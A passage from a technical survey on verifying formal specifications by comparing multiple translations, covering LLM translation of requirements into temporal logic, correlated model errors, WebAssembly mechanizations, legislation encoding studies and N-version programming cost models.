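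3. The software groups equivalent formulas together, however differently they are written.
4. If the largest group is big enough, the system accepts its formula. If not, it returns the case to a person, preferably with an example on which two groups disagree.

Suppose a model translates "the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" five times, and the operator wants a full battery at every departure:

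| Translation | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | `(not leave) W full` |
| 2 | `((not leave) U full) or G(not leave)` |
| 3 | `(F leave) implies ((not leave) U full)` |
| 4 | `not ((not full) U (leave and not full))` |
| 5 | `G(leave implies full)` |

The first four formulas are equivalent, though they look different. They let the robot leave with a flat battery if the battery was full at some earlier time, so only the fifth is right. A system that needs only four formulas to agree would adopt the wrong one, whereas a system that requires all five to agree would show the operator the sequence `{full} {} {leave} {}`, which the first four accept and the fifth rejects.

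Requiring unanimity doesn't always help. If the model produces the same wrong reading 80 per cent of the time, at least four of five translations will share it 74 per cent of the time, and all five will share it 33 per cent of the time. A hundred translations would give a better estimate of how often the model produces that reading, but about 80 of them would still be wrong.

### Error rates among accepted formulas

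Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, tested several ways of choosing among translations of 64 configuration rules for Amazon's cloud services. Claude Opus 4.6 translated each rule ten times. All ten translations were equivalent for 44 of the rules. For the other 20, the researchers deployed configurations that obeyed or broke each rule, and used the results to judge each method's choice:

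| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Too strict | Let a violation through | Chose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

One rule said that every method (an operation that other programs can call) in a web interface must have logging enabled. The largest group, four of the ten translations, accepted an interface with no methods, which Amazon counts as a violation. A group of three had the correct formula, which requires at least one method.

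The *entailment graph* in the last row arranges the candidates from strictest to most permissive and does not use the size of the groups. Starting from the strictest, the system uses a model to check whether the extra cases that each next formula allows would still obey the rule. If they would not, the search stops in that direction. In the dock example, the check would be whether a robot may leave with a flat battery because the battery was full earlier. If the answer were no, the system would keep the fifth formula, although only one translation in five produced it.

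But the search works only if the strictest candidates are strict enough. When all ten translations are equivalent, there is nothing to compare, so the formula is accepted even if it is wrong. The accuracy figures cover only the 20 rules on which the translations differed. In a larger test on 152 other statements, the researchers confirmed three choices that allowed violations. They inspected only the cases that a model had flagged, so there may have been more. Acar and Goldweber also acknowledge that one model did all the translating, judging and flagging, and could have misread a rule the same way each time.

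NeuroSTAR, the system that Saha and colleagues tested on the Virginia driving code, gets its four candidate translations from two models, each run at two temperatures. On a benchmark of robot instructions averaging nine words, all four were equivalent for 86.7 per cent of the sentences. On the driving code, whose sections are much longer, they were equivalent for only 25 per cent. NeuroSTAR settled on a formula for almost every section, but by then each model had been given all the candidates and a judge's comments on its own candidates. Agreement at that stage is weaker evidence than agreement in the first round, when each translation was produced without access to the others.

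On the robot instructions, 87.8 per cent of NeuroSTAR's final formulas were right, compared with 86.2 per cent of single translations by the same models. Its accuracy on a synthetic benchmark rose from 75.8 to 100 per cent after Saha and colleagues removed sentences whose order of events could be read in more than one way. Most of the apparent errors on the benchmark therefore came from sentences with more than one reasonable translation.

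Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, looked for ambiguous requirements by checking whether repeated translations disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. The five translations agreed for 52 requirements, while the other 12 had about four different formulas each, so the translations tended either to agree completely or to differ widely.

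Two of the requirements set thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" millilitres per minute. The solver found that the translations disagreed at exactly 200, which would have been useful to ask an engineer about. Instead, the system had the model rewrite the ambiguous requirements until its translations agreed, and only then showed the result to the user. After that, none of the 64 requirements produced a disagreement. But the model had chosen the readings, so a user who wanted a different one would have to notice the model's choice in the rewritten text. Hall and Eiers had no reference formulas, so they could not measure how many of the agreed formulas were wrong.

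Some systems vote on the answers derived from the formulas, not on the formulas themselves. In *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), models formalize logic puzzles from an American law school admission test, a solver works out the answers, and the system takes the majority answer. With 20 attempts per puzzle, this gave the right answer 78 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 94 per cent for GPT-5.2. The system can discard formalizations that allow no answer or several because each puzzle must have exactly one, but this check isn't available for ordinary requirements.

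*TheoremForge* (2026) has up to seven models vote on whether a formal mathematical statement matches the original. The vote excludes the model that wrote the statement but may include closely related models. Two Gemini models gave the same verdict 90 per cent of the time, while most pairs of judges agreed more than 75 per cent of the time.

### What Amazon's service gained from agreement

The clearest figures on accepted cases come from Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial Amazon service. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the service, and a fuller version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed results.

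The service checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy, which a model has already turned into logical rules. Three models translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion. Each translation's confidence score is the share of the three translations that imply it without ruling out its premises. The service approves an answer only if the score is high enough and the conclusion follows from the rules. When the translations differ too much, it returns two of them with a situation that fits only one.

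An and colleagues ran 563 test cases three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service should have approved 1,131 of them.

| Agreement required | Approved | Wrongly approved | Error rate among approved | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one translation) | 344 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Two of three | 205 | 14 | 6.8% | 16.9% |
| Three of three | 179 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |

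The main result is a "soundness" of 99.4 per cent when all three translations must agree. Soundness here is the share of all 1,689 decisions, including refusals, that were not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their customers want to know how likely any given request is to be wrongly approved. But someone who has just received an approval needs the error rate among approved answers, which is 5.6 per cent.

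Much of the fall in wrong approvals, from 27 to 10, occurred because the service approved less often. If it had discarded approvals at random until 179 were left, about 14 of those would have been wrong, so requiring agreement avoided only about four more errors than random refusals would have. That difference is uncertain because the service processed each case three times, and the ten wrong approvals could have come from as few as four cases.

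The three translations also relied on the same rules, which nobody had checked for this test. A mistake in a rule could make the service approve a wrong answer even if all three translations were correct. In a study of an airline's refund policy, 2 of 13 approvals were wrong before people revised the rules, and none of 20 were wrong afterwards. The sample is tiny, and the people revising the rules had seen some of the tests, but the result suggests some errors came from the rules.

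LINC, a rival method, samples several translations from one model and takes a majority vote on the solver's verdicts. It did better on accepted cases, with only one wrong approval out of 76. However, it produced no verdict for 696 of the 1,689 decisions and approved only 6.6 per cent of the valid answers.

### Why equivalence is harder to use in mathematics

*Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) applied an earlier form of this procedure to mathematics. It combined a test of whether candidates were equivalent with a test of whether they kept the original meaning. In the second test, a model translated each candidate back into ordinary language, and software measured how similar the result was to the original.

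The second test was needed because equivalence can be misleading in mathematics. Any two theorems that follow from the same axioms imply each other, so "there are infinitely many primes" is logically equivalent to "the square root of 2 is irrational". A model that translated one as the other would pass a test of equivalence. *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower definition that also preserves the structure of the statement. Equivalence is less misleading for requirements, which usually rule out some behaviour that the system could otherwise show.

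### Mistakes in translations into LTL

Models rarely have trouble with the notation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports studies in which more than 90 per cent of LTL formulas were syntactically valid, but found no study of open-ended tasks that reported a semantic error rate below 10 per cent.

*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, translate sentences from textbooks and from the *Little Tricky Logic* surveys into logic. On average across all models and prompts, only 24 per cent of the formulas were equivalent to the reference. The best combination of model and prompt, in which the model built the formula as Python code, reached 72 per cent. The most common error was applying a temporal operator to the wrong part of a sentence, and the models sometimes confused "always" with "eventually".

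The researchers later gave 56 of the survey sentences to Claude 4.5. With no worked examples in the prompt, it produced 54 formulas that they could compare with the reference. Of these, 25 were correct, 14 were too permissive, 4 were too strict, and 11 were too permissive in some cases and too strict in others. A second translation that also tended to be too permissive would expose fewer of these errors. Starting with the strictest candidate, as the entailment graph does, might help. But the tendency almost disappeared when the prompt included three examples, with 9 formulas too permissive and 7 too strict.

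Several models could also easily make the mistake of omitting a delay. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. One of its wrong formulas required an output to change at the same moment the system entered a mode, although the requirement implied a delay. People in the LTL surveys made the same kind of mistake, so a human reviewer might not notice it.

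The same kinds of formula tend to be hard for different models. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on a benchmark of 1,475 formulas. Success generally fell as the formula became longer, its temporal operators more deeply nested, or its automaton larger. The length of the English sentence predicted success less reliably. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* likewise found that a requirement's apparent complexity did not fully explain how hard it was to translate. Every model correctly translated one requirement that the researchers had rated hard.

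Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty therefore applies to these translators as well as to programmers.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Comparing the models' formulas misses an error only when the models mistranslate the same sentence into equivalent formulas. Most of the evidence on how often models choose the same wrong answer comes from multiple-choice tests.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

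Models from the same company agreed more, but models from different companies sometimes made the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even more agreement. On average, 87 per cent of the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. An expert who settled every disagreement could therefore have caught nearly all the errors, but might have had to review a large share of the questions.

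Models that fail the same question don't always give the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of about 12,000 questions. On some of these they all gave the same answer, while on others the most popular wrong answer was hardly more common than expected by chance.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shorten pairs of answers. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and xy is the two answers joined together, the distance between them is

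(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two answers share many patterns, the second adds little to the compressed length, and the distance is small. The researchers also shuffled the characters in each answer and repeated the measurement to remove the effect of character frequency.

They then compared these distances with the models' wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. They measured agreement as (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), which is zero when two models share wrong answers only as often as expected by chance. Agreement averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning barely changed agreement, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139.

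A project could use this method to choose its translators, but the relationship is weak, with a rank correlation of only −0.216 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Even the most different pairs shared more wrong answers than expected. None of the benchmarks involved writing specifications.

### Whether stronger models agree more when they are wrong

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after controlling for whether the same company developed them. Their regression for the 71-model leaderboard predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. The figure rises to about 74 per cent when both models are one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

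Strong models may agree on wrong answers because they mostly fail on questions with a particularly tempting wrong answer. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case the models could agree because they are right. For programs, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models.

Even if stronger models do agree more when they are wrong, they are wrong less often. Suppose a system accepts a formula when two models agree. Let *r* be the chance that both are right, *w* the chance that both are wrong, and *g* the chance that their formulas are equivalent when both are wrong. The error rate among accepted formulas is

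*wg* / (*wg* + *r*)

The table uses invented error rates, with values of *g* similar to those from the leaderboard.

| Models | Each wrong | Both wrong (*w*) | Same error if both wrong (*g*) | Error rate among accepted | One model's errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 10% | 60% | 7.9% | 30% |
| Stronger | 5% | 3% | 74% | 2.3% | 44% |

The accepted formulas from the stronger models are more reliable, but comparing their translations removes a smaller share of the errors. A project that upgraded its models might therefore see fewer disagreements and fewer errors but gain less from the second translation.

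The value of *g* for formulas may be quite different. Models are less likely to agree by accident on a wrong translation than on a wrong multiple-choice answer, because a sentence has endless wrong translations and a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. But *g* could still be high if most errors come from one or two common misreadings. Studies of LTL translation mostly report each model's accuracy separately, which isn't enough to estimate *g*.

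### Finding out why translations agree

Translations may agree because the sentence has only one reasonable reading. They may also agree because models trained on similar text share a tendency, such as translating every "until" with an until operator, or because one model with its own tendency produced them all. The table shows what different tests would probably reveal if the tendency leads to a wrong formula.

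| Test | Clear sentence | Habit shared by many models | Habit of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate with an unrelated model | Still agree | Still agree | Probably disagree |
| Have the commissioner reword the sentence | Still agree | May disagree | May disagree |
| Translate the formula back and then into logic again | Same formula | Probably the same formula | Probably the same formula |
| Check examples with known answers | Pass | Fail if an example covers the error | Fail if an example covers the error |

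Rewording works best when the commissioner does it. The warehouse operator might write "the robot may leave only while its battery is full", which avoids the word "until" and would probably lead most models to the right formula. The solver would then find that the two sentences' translations differ. A model asked to reword the original would probably write its own reading into the new version.

Translating back can catch a formula that doesn't match the model's interpretation of the requirement. It is much less useful when that interpretation is wrong. The model could turn `(not leave) W full` back into the operator's original sentence, misinterpret it again and produce the same formula. All 64 of Hall and Eiers's dialysis requirements passed such a test, which shows that the translations were consistent but doesn't show that they were right. A back-translation is more useful if it spells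 out the formula's consequences to a human reader, as in "Once the battery has been full, the robot may leave at any time, even if the battery is now flat."

Hall and Eiers also altered the requirements and checked whether the formulas changed. They detected 249 of 256 alterations, so the formulas were sensitive to details such as thresholds and alarm conditions. However, a formula can change whenever the text does and still misrepresent the original requirement.

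Examples with known answers are the most direct test because the answers come from someone who knows the intent. The commissioner should write them before seeing the formula, so that it doesn't influence the answers. The right examples can be hard to think of. Software can help by testing the accepted formula for known mistakes, as described earlier for LTL.

A project can also estimate its error rate by having a person review a random sample of accepted formulas. If the reviewer judges 300 formulas correctly and finds no errors, the project can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of accepted formulas are wrong. The sample has to include formulas on which the models agreed unanimously, because nobody would otherwise check them.

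## Standards and statutes formalized more than once

Published standards and laws are much longer than the sentences in most of the experiments described so far, and many people depend on them. Formalizing one can expose faults in the original text as well as in the translation. *Mechanization* means writing a standard in a form that a machine can check or run, often using a *proof assistant*, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

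### WebAssembly, mechanized once

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a low-level language that all major web browsers can run. Its designers, who included representatives of Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, wrote every rule in both English and formal notation. Typing rules determine which programs a browser may accept, and execution rules describe each step an accepted program takes.

In *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, Watt (2018) copied both sets of rules into the proof assistant Isabelle. The copy follows the draft standard almost line by line, so that someone who knows the standard can check it by eye. It takes up about 700 of the project's 11,000 lines. The rest includes proofs, a type checker and an interpreter.

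The designers had stated two properties that the language should have, but nobody had proved them. *Preservation* means that a well-typed program is still well typed after each step. *Progress* means that a well-typed program can always take another step unless it has finished or stopped with an error. Trying to prove these properties exposed several errors in the draft, of which Watt describes the most significant:

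- **Traps:** A trap is an unrecoverable error, such as division by zero, that should end the whole program. Under the draft rules, a trap could get stuck partway out of nested code, which violated progress.
- **Return:** The typing rules accepted a `return` instruction outside any function call.
- **Host functions:** A Wasm program can call functions that belong to the browser or other host. The draft restricted what these functions could do, but a function could obey the restrictions and still crash a well-typed program.

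The designers corrected all three. *Mechanising WebAssembly*, a set of slides by Watt, describes the counterexample to progress as trivial, although a leading conference had already accepted the paper that contained the error.

Watt found these errors with only one mechanization. The standard already described safe programs twice, in its typing rules and in its execution rules, and the proof failed where the two descriptions conflicted.

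Watt also ran the interpreter and several commercial Wasm engines on the same randomly generated programs. The comparison found a crash in a related compiler tool but no errors in the interpreter or the engines. The test programs were compiled from C code, so they probably contained few of the odd combinations that a proof has to consider. The interpreter was also not entirely independent, because it used the arithmetic and the program-reading code from the designers' own implementation.

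### The Isabelle and Coq versions

*Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0* (Watt, Rao and colleagues, 2021) presents an updated Isabelle formalization and a new one in Coq, another proof assistant. It reports no errors found by comparing the two.

The Coq mechanization of WebAssembly is weak evidence about what a second mechanization can find, because it was not independent of Watt's Isabelle version. Rao (2025), in *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, explains that two colleagues began the Coq version by porting Watt's definitions and consulted him as they did so. They could easily have carried over a misreading.

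The team also wanted two versions because Isabelle automates many proofs, while Coq has useful libraries for floating-point arithmetic and for reasoning about programs. In 2021 only the Coq version covered arithmetic and the decoding of program files, so the two versions could not be compared in those areas. Only the Isabelle version had been run on the official test suite, where it passed about 17,810 tests.

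Huang, a master's student, had separately written a partial mechanization in Coq. Watt and colleagues mention it as related work but do not describe comparing it with their own.

### Errors in the text and errors in the copy

Rao later updated the Coq version to Wasm 2.0, which has almost twice as many instructions. The work uncovered five errors in the official standard:

| What was wrong | Effect |
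|---|---|
| The rule for typing sequences of instructions | It rejected some valid blocks of code that contain no instructions |
| The rule for filling a function table at start-up | It rejected every such entry |
| The list of functions that may be passed outside a module | Some typing rules were too strict |
| The definition of a memory's type | It assumed that a memory never grows |
| A missing rule about the types of values | Other definitions relied on it |

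An outside contributor to the standard found the start-up error at about the same time. A capture-recapture estimate of the number of errors both people missed would also require the number the contributor found, which Rao does not give.

Proving preservation and progress does not show that a mechanization matches the standard. If someone defined Wasm's addition instruction as subtraction, both proofs would still succeed, because either operation takes two integers and returns one.

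Rao's own copy contained two misreadings of the typing rules that none of the proofs revealed. One concerned `br_table`, an instruction that jumps to one of several places in a program. Wasm 2.0 lets those places expect different types if the values supplied suit all of them, but Rao's type checker required identical types. A proof that the checker matched the typing rules should have caught this. However, Rao had also updated the `br_table` rule incorrectly, so the two agreed.

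In the other case, readers of the standard had to find for themselves every place where a module can refer to a function, and Rao missed two.

The official test suite exposed both misreadings. It also showed that the program reader, which Rao had not verified, took two numbers in the wrong order. The tests gave Rao a separate account of how the language should behave. Rao warns that when one group writes both a definition and the program checked against it, the same misreading is likely to appear in both.

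A second mechanizer who understood `br_table` could have exposed that mistake too, but one who faithfully copied the faulty memory rule would have reproduced its error.

### One source for every version

*Wasm SpecTec* (2023) presents a way to avoid copying rules by hand. An editor writes each rule once in a special language, and software generates the formal notation, the prose and an executable version. By 2023 SpecTec covered all of Wasm 2.0 except one group of instructions, and the executable version passed all 23,778 applicable tests. The developers also planned to generate definitions for several proof assistants. In 2025 the WebAssembly Community Group voted to use SpecTec for future editions of the standard.

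With this approach, nobody has to copy the rule for `br_table` into Coq and risk miscopying it, and the prose and the formal notation cannot become inconsistent. But if the editor writes the wrong rule, every version will contain it.

Proofs can still find conflicts between the typing and execution rules. Tests can find other mistakes if people write the expected results themselves. The SpecTec developers were working on generating tests automatically, but a test generated from a wrong rule would expect the wrong result.

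### Other standards with several versions

Watt and colleagues list four formalizations each of C and JavaScript, written in various proof assistants and other tools. Many cover only part of the language or simplify it. For example, the version of C used in the CompCert compiler simplifies some details of memory, and JSCert, a mechanization of JavaScript, leaves out library objects such as arrays. If two formalizations of the same language disagree, someone must rule out a deliberate simplification before blaming the standard or its translators.

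The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted rules in 1996 that let a protocol advance from "proposed standard" to "draft standard" only if at least two independent implementations, built from different code, worked together. The requirement applied to every feature, so any that two implementations had not demonstrated had to be removed.

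The rule tests whether separate groups can build compatible programs from the same text. Like other comparisons, this test can miss a misreading that the groups share.

### Three lawyers encode the same copyright provisions

Mistakes in encoding laws can be expensive. Australia's automated "robodebt" system wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and the government later agreed to a class action settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

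Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, asked three legally trained research assistants to separately encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The assistants used a logic with obligations, permissions and rules that can have exceptions. In the first week they encoded four sections without communicating. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting in which they agreed on key terms, then separately encoded three other sections.

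The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of terms or rules the two encodings had in common by the average number per encoding. They repeated the measurement after tidying up names, tenses and some faulty rule structures.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, tidied | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, tidied | 16.9% | 38.7% |

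The meeting probably explains much of the increase in shared terms, since the participants could all consult the list they had drawn up. But the experiment had only three participants and used different sections each week, so it cannot reliably estimate the meeting's effect.

The participants' rules could have low similarity even where the participants agreed about the law, because the software compared text rather than meaning. It would count "A or B implies C" as different from the equivalent pair "A implies C" and "B implies C". The participants also divided the law into terms of different sizes. One used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight.

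Some differences in form may still matter. One provision gives copyright owners a right over certain commercial rentals, but not when the work is a computer program. The first participant wrote this exclusion as a condition of the rule, while the second wrote a general rule and a separate exception. Witt and colleagues regard both approaches as technically sound.

Yet the two encodings appear to give different results when nobody has established whether a work is a computer program. In this logic, a rule applies only once all its conditions are established, so the first participant's rule would give no answer, while the second's would grant the right by default. Comparing the text of the encodings cannot distinguish this case from a harmless difference in style, but comparing their meaning could flag it for a lawyer.

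The experiment shows that discussion can give people a common vocabulary, but not that it leads them to the correct reading. Witt and colleagues consider the form of the code separately from its agreement with the law. They reach no definitive conclusion about whether the code agrees with the law, because Australian courts have the final authority on what a statute means.

### Fifteen teams encode a bankruptcy law

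In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) could check for one kind of error more directly. They asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises users on their debts. The 25 participants were 19 computer scientists, mostly students, and six law students with professional legal experience. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the other nine had one or two computer scientists.

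The passage lists debts that bankruptcy does not normally cancel, including those from fraud, family support payments and certain student debts. Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately. The researchers tested the programs on imaginary people with several kinds of debt.

Only two of the 15 programs handled this correctly, one from the six teams with a law student and one from the nine without. Adding a law student made little visible difference, although the groups were small. The participants did not notice the errors in their programs.

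Two of these teams picked at random would both have been wrong 74 per cent of the time, and three would all have been wrong 63 per cent of the time. Comparing their programs might have exposed errors more often than these figures suggest, since two faulty programs can give different advice to the same person.

The shared instructions may have contributed to the errors. They called for a program that predicts whether "this section of the statute applies" to a user's case, which sounds like a single yes-or-no question. Every team had also just practised on a program that advised people whether to wear a coat. Escher and colleagues did not test this explanation and attribute the errors mainly to differences in how lawyers and computer scientists reason.

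Discussion sometimes corrected a mistake. One computer scientist thought a "debtor" was someone owed money, but a teammate had found a different definition online, and they settled on the right one. Pairs who divided up the legal research did not have such arguments, because each person accepted what the other reported.

Another pair discussed the text but still wrongly concluded that someone who had committed fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One partner said this didn't seem right, but they accepted it because the text appeared to say it. Several teams made the same mistake.

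The law students might have caught more errors if they had tested the programs, but half of them took no part in testing. They generally left the code to their partners and accepted assurances that it worked.

Burdon (2024) distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpreting laws for coding. Each mixed team in the study by Escher and colleagues produced a single program, so the study did not test whether a lawyer and a programmer would do better by encoding the statute separately.

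Some disagreements would remain even if everyone understood the law. American courts can cancel student debts if repayment would cause "undue hardship", but they use two different tests for this. A program that follows the test used in Boston may give the wrong answer in New York. The commissioners would have to decide which courts the program should cover, or have users enter where they live.

### What a second formalization adds

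The WebAssembly errors show how much a single formalization can reveal when the text has a property to prove. Statutes rarely state a property like progress, but a lawyer can sometimes supply one. Tests based on one such property, "Assess each debt separately", exposed 13 faulty programs without comparing the programs with each other.

A second formalization is more useful where the text leaves room for interpretation. Wasm's formal notation leaves relatively little, so separate mechanizations should differ mainly because of copying errors and occasional gaps, such as the list Rao had to compile. A statute leaves much more, but many of the differences between two encodings may be stylistic.

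Researchers could measure what a second formalization adds by having two isolated groups formalize the same standard. Each group would first check its own version with proofs and tests and record every error it found. The groups would then compare their versions and count the errors neither had recorded. The WebAssembly projects could not provide this count because the Coq version began as a port of the Isabelle one.

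## Several specifications or one reviewed with care

With a fixed budget, a project can have several authors write the specification in isolation and someone judge the differences, or it can have one author write it and spend the remaining hours on review, testing and proofs of properties it should have. The better choice leaves fewer authoring errors in the final specification. Engineers have long argued about the same choice for programs, though mostly for versions whose outputs are put to a vote while the system is running.

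### Hatton's case for several versions

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that diverse programs running in parallel are significantly better than even a state-of-the-art single program, and cost-effective in the long run. He accepted that such programs don't fail independently. His argument compares how many times more reliable the best single program is than an ordinary one with how many times more reliable three ordinary programs are when they vote. If voting gives the larger improvement, the money should go on three ordinary programs.

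Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improved. It would if failures were independent. Three programs that each fail with a small probability *p* produce a wrong majority with probability about 3*p*², so voting is about 1/(3*p*) times as reliable as a single program, and halving *p* doubles the gain. Hatton assumed that the gain still rises when failures are dependent, but more slowly.

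Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this assumption against Knight and Leveson's data. They removed the worst student programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process, and recalculated the gain from voting:

| Programs removed | One program, failures per million | Majority of three, failures per million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
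| 0 | 698 | 37 | 19 |
| 4 | 191 | 26 | 7 |
| 9 | 70 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 15 | 17 | 0.18 | 92 |

(The gain of 17 given earlier for all the programs came from rounded figures.) Littlewood and colleagues regard these results as support for Hatton. However, the gain falls before it rises, and the rate in the last row, 0.18 failures per million with 12 programs left, corresponds to only about four coincident failures in the whole experiment.

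The NASA programs showed the opposite trend. Researchers tested them in six conditions with different simulated sensor failures. In the condition where single programs failed least, 38 times per million, voting made them only 2.1 times as reliable. In another, where they failed about 6,400 times per million, voting made them 64 times as reliable. These conditions changed the inputs and not the quality of the programs, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a better process. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. Their modelling showed that dependence could rise or fall as programs improve, and they called the claim that diversity is always more cost-effective "not trustworthy".

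*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) found the pattern described earlier in a collection of more than 2.5 million contest programs. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, but pairing reliable ones improved reliability by a factor of only about 100 on average. These results partly support each side.

### What the cost models assume

A report by Vouk and McAllister includes a model of costs that McAllister developed with Keith Scott of IBM. A program with reliability *r* costs

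1 / (1 − *r*)^α

where α determines how steeply costs rise. If α is 1, making a program fail a tenth as often costs ten times as much. This is roughly true of random testing, because each extra digit of reliability requires about ten times as many tests. The table compares one program with three that vote, if failures are independent and the voter is free and perfect.

| Required reliability | One program, α = 0.5 | Three programs, α = 0.5 | One program, α = 1 | Three programs, α = 1 |
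|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 6.8 | 10 | 15.3 |
| 99% | 10 | 12.3 | 100 | 50.9 |
| 99.9% | 31.6 | 22.1 | 1,000 | 163.3 |

Three programs are cheaper than one when the required reliability is high or costs rise steeply. But if the voter is as expensive and as unreliable as a program, a single program is always cheaper, a result McAllister and Scott call startling. When two specifications are compared, a judge takes the voter's place, and a judge who errs as often as the authors could waste the second author's work in the same way.

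The computer scientist Lui Sha came down on the other side. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha found that spending everything on one program is almost always better than splitting the money among three. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's, gives the formula behind this. A program survives for time *t* with probability

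R = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

where *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Splitting the effort three ways triples each program's failure rate. Take a program that fails once in ten years on average. It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first year, whereas three programs built for the same total cost have an 83 per cent chance of keeping a working majority, even if they fail independently.

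At higher reliability, though, three programs do better than one under the same formula. If one program would survive with probability 99.0 per cent, three would survive with probability 99.7 per cent. The two models nearly agree. With independent failures and α equal to 1, three programs are better under both models when a single one would be more than about 96 per cent reliable.

Real failures are not independent, but the cost function can still be used. If voting makes programs *g* times as reliable, a single program must improve by a factor of *g* to match, which multiplies its cost by *g*^α. Three programs cost three times as much as one, so voting is worthwhile when

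*g*^α > 3

With α equal to 1, the students' programs pass easily, with a gain of 19. The AI agents' programs, which gained a factor of three, only break even, and the NASA programs fall short in the condition where they were most reliable. A project team can't know *g* in advance, and Littlewood and colleagues conclude in their 2001 review that the better use of a limited budget is uncertain. They also give a reason to diversify that averages don't capture. Software quality varies greatly between developments, so a second version protects against the first being unusually bad.

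### One specification with every method

A project can also have one author use two methods, instead of having one or two authors use one method each. Littlewood and Strigini consider a project that has described the same system in two notations. It could give each document to a different team, hoping that the documents' obscure passages lead to different faults. Or it could give both documents to one team, which would consult one wherever the other was obscure and might avoid both sets of faults.

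Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons not to assume that the single team will always do as well. Mistakes are partly a matter of chance, so even two teams with the same documents would make different ones. And a team following two documents may become overloaded and make more mistakes than it would with one.

They also discuss developers who write two versions, use the second only to test the first, and deploy only the first. For programs, this loses the second version's protection on every input the tests missed. The loss is much smaller for LTL formulas, because a complete search covers every trace before the system is deployed. Once the commissioners have judged the differences, they can usually discard the second specification.

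A partial second specification may bring even more benefit for the effort. The University of Illinois slides recommend pairing a complex program with a simple backup that meets only the safety-critical requirements, since a program with less to do is easier to get right. For the warehouse, the partial specification would be a property such as "no robot leaves with less than half a charge". Someone could write it in minutes, and software could then check whether the full specification implies it. In the bankruptcy experiment, tests of one such property exposed 13 faulty programs out of 15. A property catches only the errors that violate it, so its author has to know what could go wrong.

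### Writing and reviewing

A second author hasn't seen the first specification and so can't be influenced by it, but spends most of their hours on passages that both authors get right. A reviewer costs less because they avoid that work, but they tend to judge only what is written.

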